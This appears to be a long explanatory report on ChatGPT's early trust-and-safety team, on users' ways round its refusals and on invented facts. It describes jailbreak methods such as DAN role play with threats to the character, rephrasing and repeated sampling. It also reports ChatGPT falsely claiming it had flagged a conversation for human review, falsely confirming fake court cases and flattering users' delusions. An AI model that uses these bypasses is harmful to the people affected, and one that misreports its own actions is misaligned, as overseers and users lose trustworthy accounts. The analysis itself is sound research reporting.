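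The latest revision took effect on 20 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), it clarifies protections for children and teenagers, requirements for high-stakes uses and limits on training competing models with ChatGPT's output. It also sets out approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses, and for intermediaries that give others access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI stopped approving ordinary applications in advance four years earlier, but it still requires permission for the uses and customers it considers most sensitive.

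## The trust-and-safety team: staff, tools and workload

At most technology companies, the trust-and-safety team decides what happens to users who send messages that a filter flags or a policy prohibits. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it had been enforcing its rules on software developers for about two years. Its only earlier product with a mass audience, DALL·E 2, had been open to everyone for two months.

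### What the work involves

Suppose someone uses a chatbot to write messages that trick pensioners out of their savings. The company first needs a rule against fraud that is clear enough to apply. Then software or another user has to notice the messages, and a reviewer has to judge whether the author is a fraudster or a bank employee preparing a training course. The team can warn a fraudster, restrict the account or close it. If the user appeals, someone has to review the case again. Some cases also go to outside authorities. American companies, for instance, must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house.

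Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, and Todor Markov, who built its moderation tools, discussed their work on a 2023 podcast. According to the Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, they saw the problem less as bad text than as bad behaviour by particular people. One message asking a stranger about his golf game is harmless, but two hundred from one account are probably the start of a scam. A team that works this way needs tools that show an account's activity over time, which a filter that scores one text at a time does not do.

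### Policing developers

Steven Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020 to manage product safety. The company had about 180 employees, of whom about 30 worked in Applied, the group that turned its research into products. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *OpenAI's Identity Crisis* that the job might have involved a lot of diplomacy between colleagues who disagreed about when a model was fit to release. But within about a week, some of those colleagues announced that they were leaving to found Anthropic.

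Adler's job was to decide which uses of its models OpenAI would accept, how to detect customers who broke the rules, and how to respond. OpenAI had no content policy yet. Its terms banned obvious abuses such as illegal surveillance, but did not settle harder questions, such as how to handle erotica or racist violence in fiction. Adler called the company's content filter "really, really inaccurate". He quickly made some improvements by changing the score at which it flagged a text, and later worked on a replacement and then on the moderation tool that OpenAI released in August 2022. He had few engineers to help him, so many other improvements had to wait.

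One serious case in this period involved AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from Latitude in which players typed what their characters did and GPT-3 continued the story. In spring 2021, OpenAI discovered through a new monitoring system that some players were steering the game into sexual scenes involving children, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, which draws on reporting by Wired. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one," Sam Altman said in a statement quoted by Utah Business. On 26 April, Latitude began testing a system to block such material.

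In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says that it learned that players were publishing such stories and then approached OpenAI itself. But the other accounts agree that OpenAI raised its concerns first, and they are more convincing because they were written closer to the events. Latitude admits that it was unprepared and made decisions that broke its players' trust.

Adler gave more detail in a New York Times essay in October 2025, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*. He does not name the customer, but his description fits AI Dungeon. One analysis found that more than 30 percent of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd", and sometimes the model had introduced the sexual content itself. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models. Adler says the company was worried about users who became intensely attached to chatbots, and that it lacked the tools to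 manage erotic use safely. He says it did not object to erotica itself.

The episode gave OpenAI useful but limited experience for ChatGPT. OpenAI learned that its reviews of customers could miss what their users did, and that monitoring could find it. But it did not have to deal with the players directly, as it would with ChatGPT's users. It put pressure on one company, Latitude, which depended entirely on OpenAI's models, and Latitude built the filter and took the complaints.

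### The team in November 2022

Willner had unusually good experience for the job. He started at Facebook in 2008, helping users reset their passwords, then joined its original team of moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*. He later built the team that wrote Airbnb's community rules. He came to OpenAI as a consultant after leaving Airbnb in 2021 and became its first head of trust and safety in February 2022, according to NDTV. ChatGPT came out about nine months later.

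By then Adler, who had long experience of policing OpenAI's products, was preparing its next model, GPT-4. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he led the deployment of GPT-4 from shortly before the model finished training, in about August 2022, until the first approvals for early customers.

The public evidence for the size of Willner's team is weak. Intelligibberish (2026), a website that summarises Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, says the team "numbered barely a dozen people" when ChatGPT went viral. The figure is second-hand and comes from a piece openly hostile to OpenAI. However, it is plausible for a company of 300, and Hao and Charlie Warzel also described the trust-and-safety staff as small in their 2023 Atlantic article. The count probably leaves out Markov and other researchers who built safety tools, as well as the outside reviewers OpenAI used to monitor content.

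The shortage of engineers is better documented. Evan Morikawa, who managed much of OpenAI's engineering, told Gergely (2023) in *Inside OpenAI* that Applied had about 30 engineers in summer 2022. They ran the services for GPT-3, the code-writing model Codex, DALL·E 2 and several other products. A few of them joined some designers and researchers to build the chatbot, with a separate code repository and computer cluster. Starting afresh let them work quickly, but it may also have meant that monitoring tools built for the older products did not automatically cover the new one, though Morikawa does not discuss this.

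The team's main tools were the moderation filter and software for monitoring traffic. The team could also close accounts, but it did not have a reliable way to find people who kept breaking the rules and ban them automatically.

### What failed under load

In the fullest account of the months after the launch, Hao and Warzel reported that OpenAI's servers crashed repeatedly as traffic grew, and so did the tool that employees used to monitor traffic. Even when the tool worked, employees could learn little from it about what users were doing. Safety staff tried to make ChatGPT refuse more kinds of abuse but struggled to build an automatic ban for repeat offenders.

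Such a ban matters because people cannot review millions of messages. The hypothetical filter described earlier flags 28,800 of every million messages, most of them by mistake. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per flag, the daily workload is as follows.

| Messages a day | Flags | Hours of review | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,880 | 24 | 3 |
| 5 million | 144,000 | 1,200 | 150 |

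The traffic levels in the table are plausible. The first row assumes that the highest bet in OpenAI's staff pool was right and that each user sent one message a day. The second assumes one message for each of the five million daily visits that Kevin Roose reported in February 2023. Twelve people could have reviewed all the messages in the first row with time to spare, but only 8 percent of those in the second, even working full shifts on nothing else.

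Software that banned any account with, say, three flags would soon ban many of the most active innocent users. If 2 percent of harmless messages are wrongly flagged, someone who sends 100 of them can expect two flags and has a 32 percent chance of at least three. A better rule would consider how serious the flags are, how often they occur and whether a person has confirmed any of them. That would require reliable records for each account, and OpenAI's monitoring tool was barely working.

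The problem grew worse in March 2023, when OpenAI began letting other companies build ChatGPT's model into their own services. According to Hao and Warzel, the monitoring tool gave employees little idea which of these services the traffic came from, so abuse became harder to trace. Fraudsters also opened accounts in bulk to collect the free credit that OpenAI gave each new developer. This cost the company money and weakened its bans, because abusers with spare accounts could switch to another when one was closed. OpenAI moved some of its few trust-and-safety staff from other kinds of abuse to fraud.

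Computing power was also short, and OpenAI took some from its researchers to keep ChatGPT running. The shortage probably helped the trust-and-safety team on balance, because it limited the number of users to monitor.

Some attackers needed individual attention. In a talk reported in LeadDev's *How OpenAI fought off security threats and GPU shortages to scale ChatGPT* (2023), Morikawa said that if OpenAI blocked them, "they'd immediately know and adapt". In one case the security team sent the attackers responses about cats instead, and one of them wrote back with advice on how to respond next time. This approach took staff time, and a company can't use it for every abuser.

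### The hiring dispute

OpenAI's leaders disagreed about how quickly to add staff. Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that, when the company had about 300 employees, Altman wanted to hire around 100 more while other executives wanted about 500. They compromised on 250 to 300, but the company ended up hiring more than that. Morikawa's figures support her claim that hiring exceeded the compromise. He put OpenAI's staff at roughly 700 in late 2023, about 400 more than at ChatGPT's launch, and the company must have hired more people than that because some left.

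Altman wanted to keep the company lean. As head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, before he ran OpenAI full time, he advised founders to put off hiring as long as possible because employees are expensive and make a company harder to coordinate. Morikawa made a similar argument to LeadDev, saying his group had tried to stay small to keep its "iterative, scrappy, get-stuff-done culture". He thought this gave engineers a strong sense of ownership, but said it also created a lot of technical debt, meaning quick fixes in the code that somebody has to repair later.

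Keeping a company small works well for building a product, since ten engineers can write software for a million users about as easily as for a thousand, and fifty might take longer. It works much less well for reviewing abuse, because that work grows with the number of users. OpenAI needed either many more reviewers or more engineers on safety tools, and a general preference for a small company made both harder to get.

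However, little can be learned about launch day from the dispute, because even if Altman had agreed to 500 hires at once, most would have needed months to arrive and learn the job. The dispute also covered the whole company, so more hires would not necessarily have meant a larger trust-and-safety team. Hao told Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that ChatGPT's success drove two factions apart. One wanted to launch more products while OpenAI was the most sought-after start-up in Silicon Valley, and the other saw the unexpected and sometimes abusive uses as a reason to slow down.

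### Was the team understaffed?

The team was far too small for the traffic ChatGPT received, though a dozen people would have been enough for the traffic OpenAI expected. A chatbot with 50,000 users would have added little to their existing work on developers and DALL·E 2.

Comparison with Twitter gives some idea of the gap. Twitter later told Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, that 4,062 people, including contractors, worked on trust and safety worldwide just before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. It had about 238 million daily users, so it had roughly 17 trust-and-safety workers per million users. Altman put ChatGPT's daily users at six million in early 2023, which would have called for about 100 people at Twitter's ratio.

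That number is too high for a chatbot. A Twitter post can reach millions of people, while ChatGPT shows each answer only to the person who asked. Twitter also had to deal with harassment between users and impersonation disputes, which hardly arose in ChatGPT. But even a quarter of Twitter's ratio would have meant about 25 people for ChatGPT alone, and OpenAI's team had other products to monitor.

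It is therefore fair to call the team understaffed, though the word puts too much emphasis on reviewers. Another fifty reviewers would have had little to work with while the monitoring tool kept failing. Assigning a few engineers to that tool and to automatic bans before the launch would probably have helped more, but OpenAI had only about 30 engineers for everything it sold.

Most of the detailed claims about these months come from anonymous current and former employees. OpenAI declined to cooperate with Hao's book, so her account of the hiring dispute lacks the company's version. Employees who felt overwhelmed may also have been more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But Adler and Morikawa spoke under their own names, and neither has described OpenAI as having spare engineers.

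### Staff and tools since 2022

Willner resigned as head of trust and safety in July 2023, less than eight months after the launch. He said the job had become hard to combine with raising young children, and that OpenAI was "going through a high-intensity phase in its development", according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role*. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company at the time. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over the team temporarily, and Willner stayed on as an adviser until the end of the year, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety, Dave Willner, steps down* (2023).

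Trust and safety has since grown into several specialised teams. One of them, Account & Platform Integrity, deals with fraud, impersonation and scams, according to OpenAI's advertisement for a *Fraud & Risk Analyst* in London. In 2023 the company had reassigned staff from other kinds of abuse to do this work. Gizmodo reported in October 2025 that OpenAI also has reviewers who read conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone, and who can contact the police if they think the danger is imminent. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress.

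Since February 2024 OpenAI has also published reports on organised abuse. By October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam that often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine. The scammers found them by replying to their social media posts about golf. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had banned a group of Russian ChatGPT users for promoting the International Burke Institute, partly through invented people. One clue was an English article on the institute's website that used "svetofor", the Russian word for traffic light.

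A filter would not have caught either group, since a friendly remark about golf breaks no rule. Investigators had to connect many accounts and compare the accounts' text with material elsewhere on the internet. The reports are good evidence that OpenAI now has people who can do this, but weaker evidence of how much abuse it stops, because a list of 40 networks doesn't show how many others went unnoticed or how long the team took to find these.

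Adler left OpenAI after four years and has since made some of the more specific criticisms of the company. In 2025 he studied the conversations of Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner whom ChatGPT had convinced over some 300 hours that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reported his findings in Fortune. OpenAI already had classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that could detect ChatGPT validating Brooks too readily, but Adler said their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

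OpenAI's support staff also failed Brooks. He wrote to them several times, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the conversation. They sent mostly generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings, and did not pass the case to the trust-and-safety team. ChatGPT had also told him that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it could not do. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress.

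This is one case, and Adler had left the company, so he could not see how its systems were connected. But the support emails are hard to dismiss, and they show a different problem from the one in 2022, when OpenAI lacked tools that could find a user in trouble. By 2025 it had such tools, and the user had reported the problem himself, but nobody with the authority to act heard about it. Adler recommends that OpenAI staff its support teams properly and use the safety tools it already has. In his New York Times essay, he also called for regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, with figures that show whether things are improving.

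OpenAI has also released products despite warnings from some staff. In spring 2025 it tested a new version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH, that users preferred and came back to more often. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone said that it felt off, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with their delusions. In 2026 Wired reported further complaints from employees about pressure to release products.

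## How users got around the refusals

Within a week of the launch, people were posting ChatGPT's worst answers alongside its best. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an item in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes "an avalanche of tweets" from AI specialists testing the chatbot's limits. The AI Incident Database's *Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease* collects 11 tweets, posts and articles, seven of them from December 2022.

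### The first two weeks

Some of the best-known examples came from Steven Piantadosi, who runs a laboratory on computation and language at the University of California, Berkeley. On 4 December he posted short computer programs that he had asked ChatGPT to write. One program for deciding whether a person should be tortured selected anyone from North Korea, Syria or Iran, as The Intercept (2022) reported. Another identified only White or Asian men as good scientists, according to *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails* (Alba, 2022).

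The Intercept's reporter then asked for a program to identify air travellers who posed a security risk. ChatGPT wrote one that raised a traveller's score for being Syrian, Iraqi, Afghan or North Korean, or for having visited those countries. It gave an invented American who had been to Syria and Iraq a score of 3, and an invented Syrian a score of 4. On some attempts ChatGPT refused, explaining that such a program would be discriminatory, but it wrote the code when the reporter kept asking.

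Other users got song lyrics saying that women in lab coats were probably there to clean the floor. The Times reported that developers claimed to have tricked the chatbot into giving tips on building bombs and stealing cars. In 2023 Vice reported that the chatbot had produced sexual text about children during adult role play. OpenAI had good reason to expect this, because it had confronted the same problem in 2021 with the game AI Dungeon.

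The refusals often held when people asked directly. Alba noted that ChatGPT would not list the merits of Nazi ideology. Benjamin Wittes of Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, tried to get antisemitic text out of it and wrote on 10 December that it was "remarkably resistant". He and his colleagues later got around the refusals and obtained highly offensive material about women, Jews and the Holocaust.

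Posted examples don't show how often the refusals failed, because people share the answers that shocked them and leave out the refusals that came before.

### A jailbreak that spread

The most famous jailbreak of the period came from a 22-year-old student called Walker. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) describes how, in December 2022, he asked ChatGPT to play DAN, a character without the chatbot's usual restrictions. In character, ChatGPT offered opinions on Hitler, blamed the CIA for President Kennedy's murder and answered a question about how to inflict pain. Walker posted his prompt on Reddit, where other users copied and extended it.

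Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked. They suspected OpenAI had intervened, and the company declined to comment. They changed the wording until it worked again and published the results as numbered versions. The fifth, in February 2023, added an invented threat to the character's existence and went viral. At the end of March, *ChatGPT* (2023), a report by the European Union's police agency, Europol, said that no working version was available but that people kept finding other workarounds.

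Walker had to experiment to find a jailbreak, but once it was shared, anyone could use it by copying and pasting. By April, Metz (2023) was describing jailbreaking as a hobby in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*. OpenAI had to block every successful wording, because hobbyists needed only one that still worked.

### Why a learned refusal fails

ChatGPT had learned to refuse from examples that human raters had ranked, so it refused most reliably when requests resembled those examples. Piantadosi's request for a program about scientists looked more like a programming exercise with race and gender as inputs than a racist question, and the usual good answer to a programming exercise is a working program. The moderation filter probably had little to flag either, since a few lines of code listing countries contain no slur or threat.

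Role play creates a second difficulty because it brings the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse. A user who asks the model to play a character wants it to stay in character, and a refusal breaks the role. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* identifies role play as the key to getting past the safeguards. OpenAI had seen a simpler form of this conflict in InstructGPT, which produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 when researchers told it to be offensive.

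The invented threat worked for a similar reason. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Washington Post that the model predicts which word is most likely to come next. "What makes them great is what makes them vulnerable," he said of chatbots. In ordinary writing, a character whose life is in danger usually gives in, and ChatGPT could produce that continuation without being afraid.

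Users could also get past a refusal by repeating the request, because ChatGPT picks each word partly at random. OpenAI had warned in its launch post that ChatGPT was sensitive to small changes in wording and to repeated attempts at the same prompt. If a model refuses a request 95 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, a user has a 40 percent chance of getting an answer within ten attempts and a 64 percent chance within twenty. Chance alone may explain what happened to The Intercept's reporter.

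All these failures were possible because refusal training had made harmful answers less likely without removing the model's ability to write them. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Alba that such systems learn statistical associations between words, including racist and sexist ones, and draw on them whenever they write. After Piantadosi's thread, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to decline the question about scientists. That fixed one answer, but the model would still have had the same associations when asked about surgeons or judges.

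Sam Altman suggested that users click the "thumbs down" button on such answers to help the system improve. Piantadosi told Alba he was disappointed that OpenAI was leaving the problem to its users, and called for a serious look at the system's design, training data and goals. His criticism was reasonable, because a user who sets out to get a racist answer is unlikely to mark it as a bad one, and someone who already shares the prejudice may not notice anything wrong.

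### What OpenAI staff had expected

Jan Leike and Sandhini Agarwal, who helped build ChatGPT, both told Heaven they had known jailbreaks were possible. According to The Verge, the team worried about jailbreaks just after the launch, while refreshing Twitter to see the public's reaction. The launch post said that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias.

Agarwal said that in the weeks after the launch, staff looked at "some of the most terrible examples that people had found", assessed each one and discussed how to fix it. Some had gone viral on Twitter, and people had contacted OpenAI privately about others. Heaven mentions songs about God's love for rapist priests and code for stealing credit card numbers. OpenAI added the jailbreaks it found to its training and testing data.

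Agarwal said many of these cases were jailbreaks, and that users had to try "convoluted methods" to get the model to say something bad. That fits DAN, but not Piantadosi's requests, which asked directly for a program. It also doesn't fit the methods in an Insider article in the AI Incident Database, which reported that users could get past the safeguards by rephrasing a question or telling the chatbot to ignore them. OpenAI's launch post had asked for reports of harmful answers under "non-adversarial conditions", meaning when nobody was trying to trick the model, and several of the early examples came close to meeting that description.

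OpenAI knew jailbreaks were possible but wasn't ready for them. Leike said it was very hard to anticipate the real safety problems before release, so the team focused heavily on monitoring how people used the system and reacting to what it saw. That plan was reasonable if OpenAI could see what users were doing, but its monitoring tool was crashing under the traffic, and staff were learning about some of the worst answers from Twitter.

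John Schulman told Heaven that he had underestimated how much people would care about politics. In January 2023, National Review said the chatbot had gone "woke". According to CBS News, its examples included a request for a story in which Donald Trump beat Joe Biden in a debate, and ChatGPT's refusal to write a story criticising drag queen story hours for children. *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone* (Bass, 2023) reported that by February the online right was calling it "WokeGPT".

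Semafor's *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump* separates the accusation that OpenAI employees deliberately made the model refuse certain political questions from the accusation that they programmed its answers to lean left. Semafor concluded that the evidence pointed to unintentional bias, some of it from the internet text used in training.

On 16 February OpenAI published part of its guidelines for raters, in which it told them not to favour any political group. It called any biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features" and promised clearer instructions. The guidelines are decent evidence that OpenAI didn't plan a political bias, but ChatGPT's answers could still lean politically. Raters may share political assumptions without being told to, just as they had rewarded ChatGPT for repeating that it was a language model.

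These complaints also made jailbreaks harder to fix. People who had obtained bomb-making tips wanted the model to refuse more, while National Review objected to a refusal. Making ChatGPT more cautious overall would have addressed the first criticism but led to more complaints about refusals.

### Shocking answers and documented harm

Most of the early examples show what users could get ChatGPT to write, but very few show that anyone was harmed. A fictional character's opinion of Hitler embarrassed OpenAI but probably did little harm to the student who asked for it. Piantadosi's torture program would have hurt people only if someone had used it. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor at Texas A&M University, told The Intercept that such use was a concern because people may treat a prejudiced judgement as more objective when it comes from a machine.

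For a report published on 27 March 2023, Europol held workshops where its specialists in areas including organised crime, cybercrime and terrorism examined how criminals could exploit ChatGPT. They found that users could get round many of the safeguards fairly easily, and they obtained information relevant to crimes from burglary to child sexual abuse. All their examples still worked when they tried them on GPT-4, and some of the answers were more advanced.

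Europol's result and OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was much less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests can both be true, because OpenAI measured an average over a fixed set of requests, whereas Europol's specialists returned to cases in which they had already succeeded. OpenAI's average is a better guide to casual misuse, and Europol's check to what a determined criminal could do.

The workshops showed that ChatGPT could be misused, but not that anyone had misused it. Europol's public report describes no victim, arrest or investigation. In it, Europol wrote that malicious actors quickly used ChatGPT to create malware, but its source is a December 2022 blog post in which the security company Check Point demonstrated an attack. Europol also wrote a longer version for police forces only, which may contain actual cases. In May it sent the public version to the EU member states' delegations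 in Brussels.

Europol acknowledged that everything ChatGPT told its specialists was already freely available online. It argued that the chatbot still made crime easier, because a beginner could ask follow-up questions instead of searching for each step. This did help, but how much depended on the crime. Someone who wants to make a bomb still has to get the materials and handle them safely, and in 2022 ChatGPT could give him wrong instructions.

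Europol's case is strongest for fraud. People could recognize many phishing emails, which trick them into handing over passwords or money, by their bad grammar and spelling, but ChatGPT could write fluent ones for someone with only basic English. A fraudster often doesn't need a jailbreak for this, because a polite request to confirm a delivery address reads the same whether it comes from a shop or a thief, so the model has no obvious reason to refuse.

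Better refusals would therefore have done little to stop the most plausible kind of misuse. OpenAI would have had to track what accounts were doing over time, and it had only a small trust-and-safety team and unreliable tools to do this. The shortage of documented cases in early 2023 is weak evidence that misuse was rare, because OpenAI was poorly equipped to detect it and victims could not tell whether a person or a chatbot had written the email.

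### Resistance to jailbreaks in 2026

Jailbreaking the best-protected models now takes far more work, but government testers can still do it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two years of tests in which the institute's staff posed as attackers. In every system they tested, they found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many kinds of harmful requests. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates the findings to 18 December 2025.

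The institute compared how two models released six months apart handled requests related to biological weapons and similar dangers. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than 7 hours and a new method to jailbreak the second.

Companies have protected some subjects better than others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reported that getting around refusals took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A chatbot can therefore be very hard to use for making a pathogen and still produce the sort of offensive text that users shared widely on Twitter in December 2022.

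Across the models in a public attack competition, the institute found that capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attacks. It attributed the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

OpenAI's own effort has grown greatly since the two-week sprint of 2022. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI used computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls the resulting safeguards the company's most robust yet.

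The UK institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing up to GPT-5.6's launch, according to a summary of the system card by the security company Penligent. Some took only hours to find, but unlike ordinary users, the testers had extensive access and partial knowledge of the defences.

Outside testers working under other conditions had less success. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for either GPT-5.6 Sol (the largest GPT-5.6 model) or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

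Forkast reported that the US government had Fable 5 taken out of service in June 2026 because the model was vulnerable to jailbreaks, and lifted the restrictions on 1 July.

In September, OpenAI reported further progress with GPT-6 Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which automated attackers adjusted their approach after each reply, and a model passed only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models, even without the additional filters used in public. In a separate test where users tried to override higher-priority instructions, Astra followed those instructions 99.99 percent of the time.

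## Invented facts: a known fault at a new scale

ChatGPT could invent facts in response to an ordinary question, whereas getting it to write something hateful usually took some effort. OpenAI's team had named factuality as its biggest concern before the release. An article in Communications of the ACM noted that ChatGPT made the same kinds of mistakes as its predecessors and could not reliably count to four. Unlike them, it had more than a million users within days.

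### Why OpenAI had no fix

In its launch post, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix.

One problem was that reinforcement learning had no "source of truth". The reward model predicts which answer a rater would prefer and has no store of facts to check the answer against. An invented book title that looks right to a rater can therefore score as well as a real one.

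Another was that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly.

The last reason was that human trainers wrote the example answers. The right answer for the model depends on what the model knows, but trainers can only write what they know themselves. If a trainer confidently and correctly describes a battle that the model's training text never mentions, the model learns to answer such questions confidently even when it lacks the facts. If the trainer writes "I don't know" about a battle that the text covers well, the model learns to withhold a good answer.

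OpenAI added that ChatGPT could claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the user slightly reworded it.

### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gave a fuller explanation almost three years later. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

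A model can learn spelling from patterns across many examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. The date has to appear in its training data, preferably often. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, while someone else's may appear only in an obituary.

Kalai and colleagues used an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how often this causes errors. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a collection of text are about people whose birthdays appear in it only once, then about a fifth of the birthday statements in the next batch of similar text will probably be about people who were not in the collection. A model trained to imitate such text will also give unfamiliar birthdays roughly that often, and nearly all the dates will be wrong.

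For facts with no pattern, they proved that the following holds with at least 99 percent probability:

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's answers that are false, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $s$ is the share of those examples whose fact appears only once. The number $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a billion examples and $s = 0.2$, err is at least $0.19 - \delta$.

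The term $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 percent chance. Similarly, a well-calibrated model assigns answers probabilities that roughly match their frequency in real text. Ordinary training on text pushes $\delta$ towards zero, so a model that imitates text well should make these errors even if every sentence in its training data is true. Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a year after ChatGPT's launch.

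The proof covers only base models, which have only learned to predict text, so it does not show that every chatbot must invent facts. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Later training could teach a chatbot to do something similar, so they also had to explain why that training so often fails.

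### How tests reward guessing

They answer that developers tune models to do well on tests, and that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model reliably gives the right answer to 60 of 100 questions, and a guess on each of the other 40 has a 25 percent chance of being right. If it declines to answer those 40, it scores 60 and gives no false answers. If it guesses, on average it will score 70 and give 30 false answers. A developer who compares only the scores will choose the version that guesses.

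Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.5$, the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, so the guessing model's score falls to 40, while the model that declines still scores 60. With $t = 0.9$, the penalty is nine points and the guessing model scores −200.

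The researchers examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. They argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

This explanation probably fits later models better than the first ChatGPT. Its trainers ranked answers partly for truthfulness instead of marking them right or wrong. But OpenAI found that they preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, which is a similar bias. A trainer who can't check every detail may well prefer a detailed invention to a short admission of ignorance.

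### Stack Overflow

The volunteer moderators of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, were the first large group to complain. On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, they banned answers written with it. According to the original notice, quoted by Willison (2022), people had posted thousands of answers that looked good but were often wrong, and many of the people posting lacked the expertise or willingness to check them.

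Producing an answer took a moment, but often only an expert who read it carefully could tell that it was bad. That difference in effort overwhelmed the volunteers. They decided to penalise users instead of judging posts one by one, even when a particular post was acceptable. OpenAI's trust-and-safety staff similarly preferred to look at an account's behaviour over time.

The moderators called the ban temporary because only those on the site that weekend had agreed to it. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) shows that the ban was still in force in July 2026. By then it covered all generative AI, including its use to reword an answer a person had written.

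### Court cases that did not exist

In the best-known case, a New York lawyer named Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research. His client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late. Schwartz asked ChatGPT for court decisions that would support extending the deadline, and then for more. Another lawyer at the firm, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting document without reading any of the cases and filed it on 1 March 2023.

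Six of the cases were invented. Judge Castel described their flaws in detail in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). One decision, "Varghese", began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another cited itself as precedent.

Schwartz testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". He had never used it before and had heard about it from the press and his family. When he asked whether the Varghese case was real, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and that he could find it in the main legal databases. Asking the chatbot again doesn't verify a case, because a model that can generate a fake case can just as easily generate a false assurance that it is real.

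However, Castel did not accept that Schwartz had simply been deceived. Schwartz had looked for the full text of Varghese and failed to find it. Avianca's lawyers said in March that they could not find the cases either. The court ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to provide copies in April, but they did not admit what had happened until late May. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

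ChatGPT's false answers led to the first filing, and the lawyers' conduct over the next twelve weeks made the consequences much worse. A warning could have helped prevent that filing, but not the lawyers' later conduct.

### False accusations against real people

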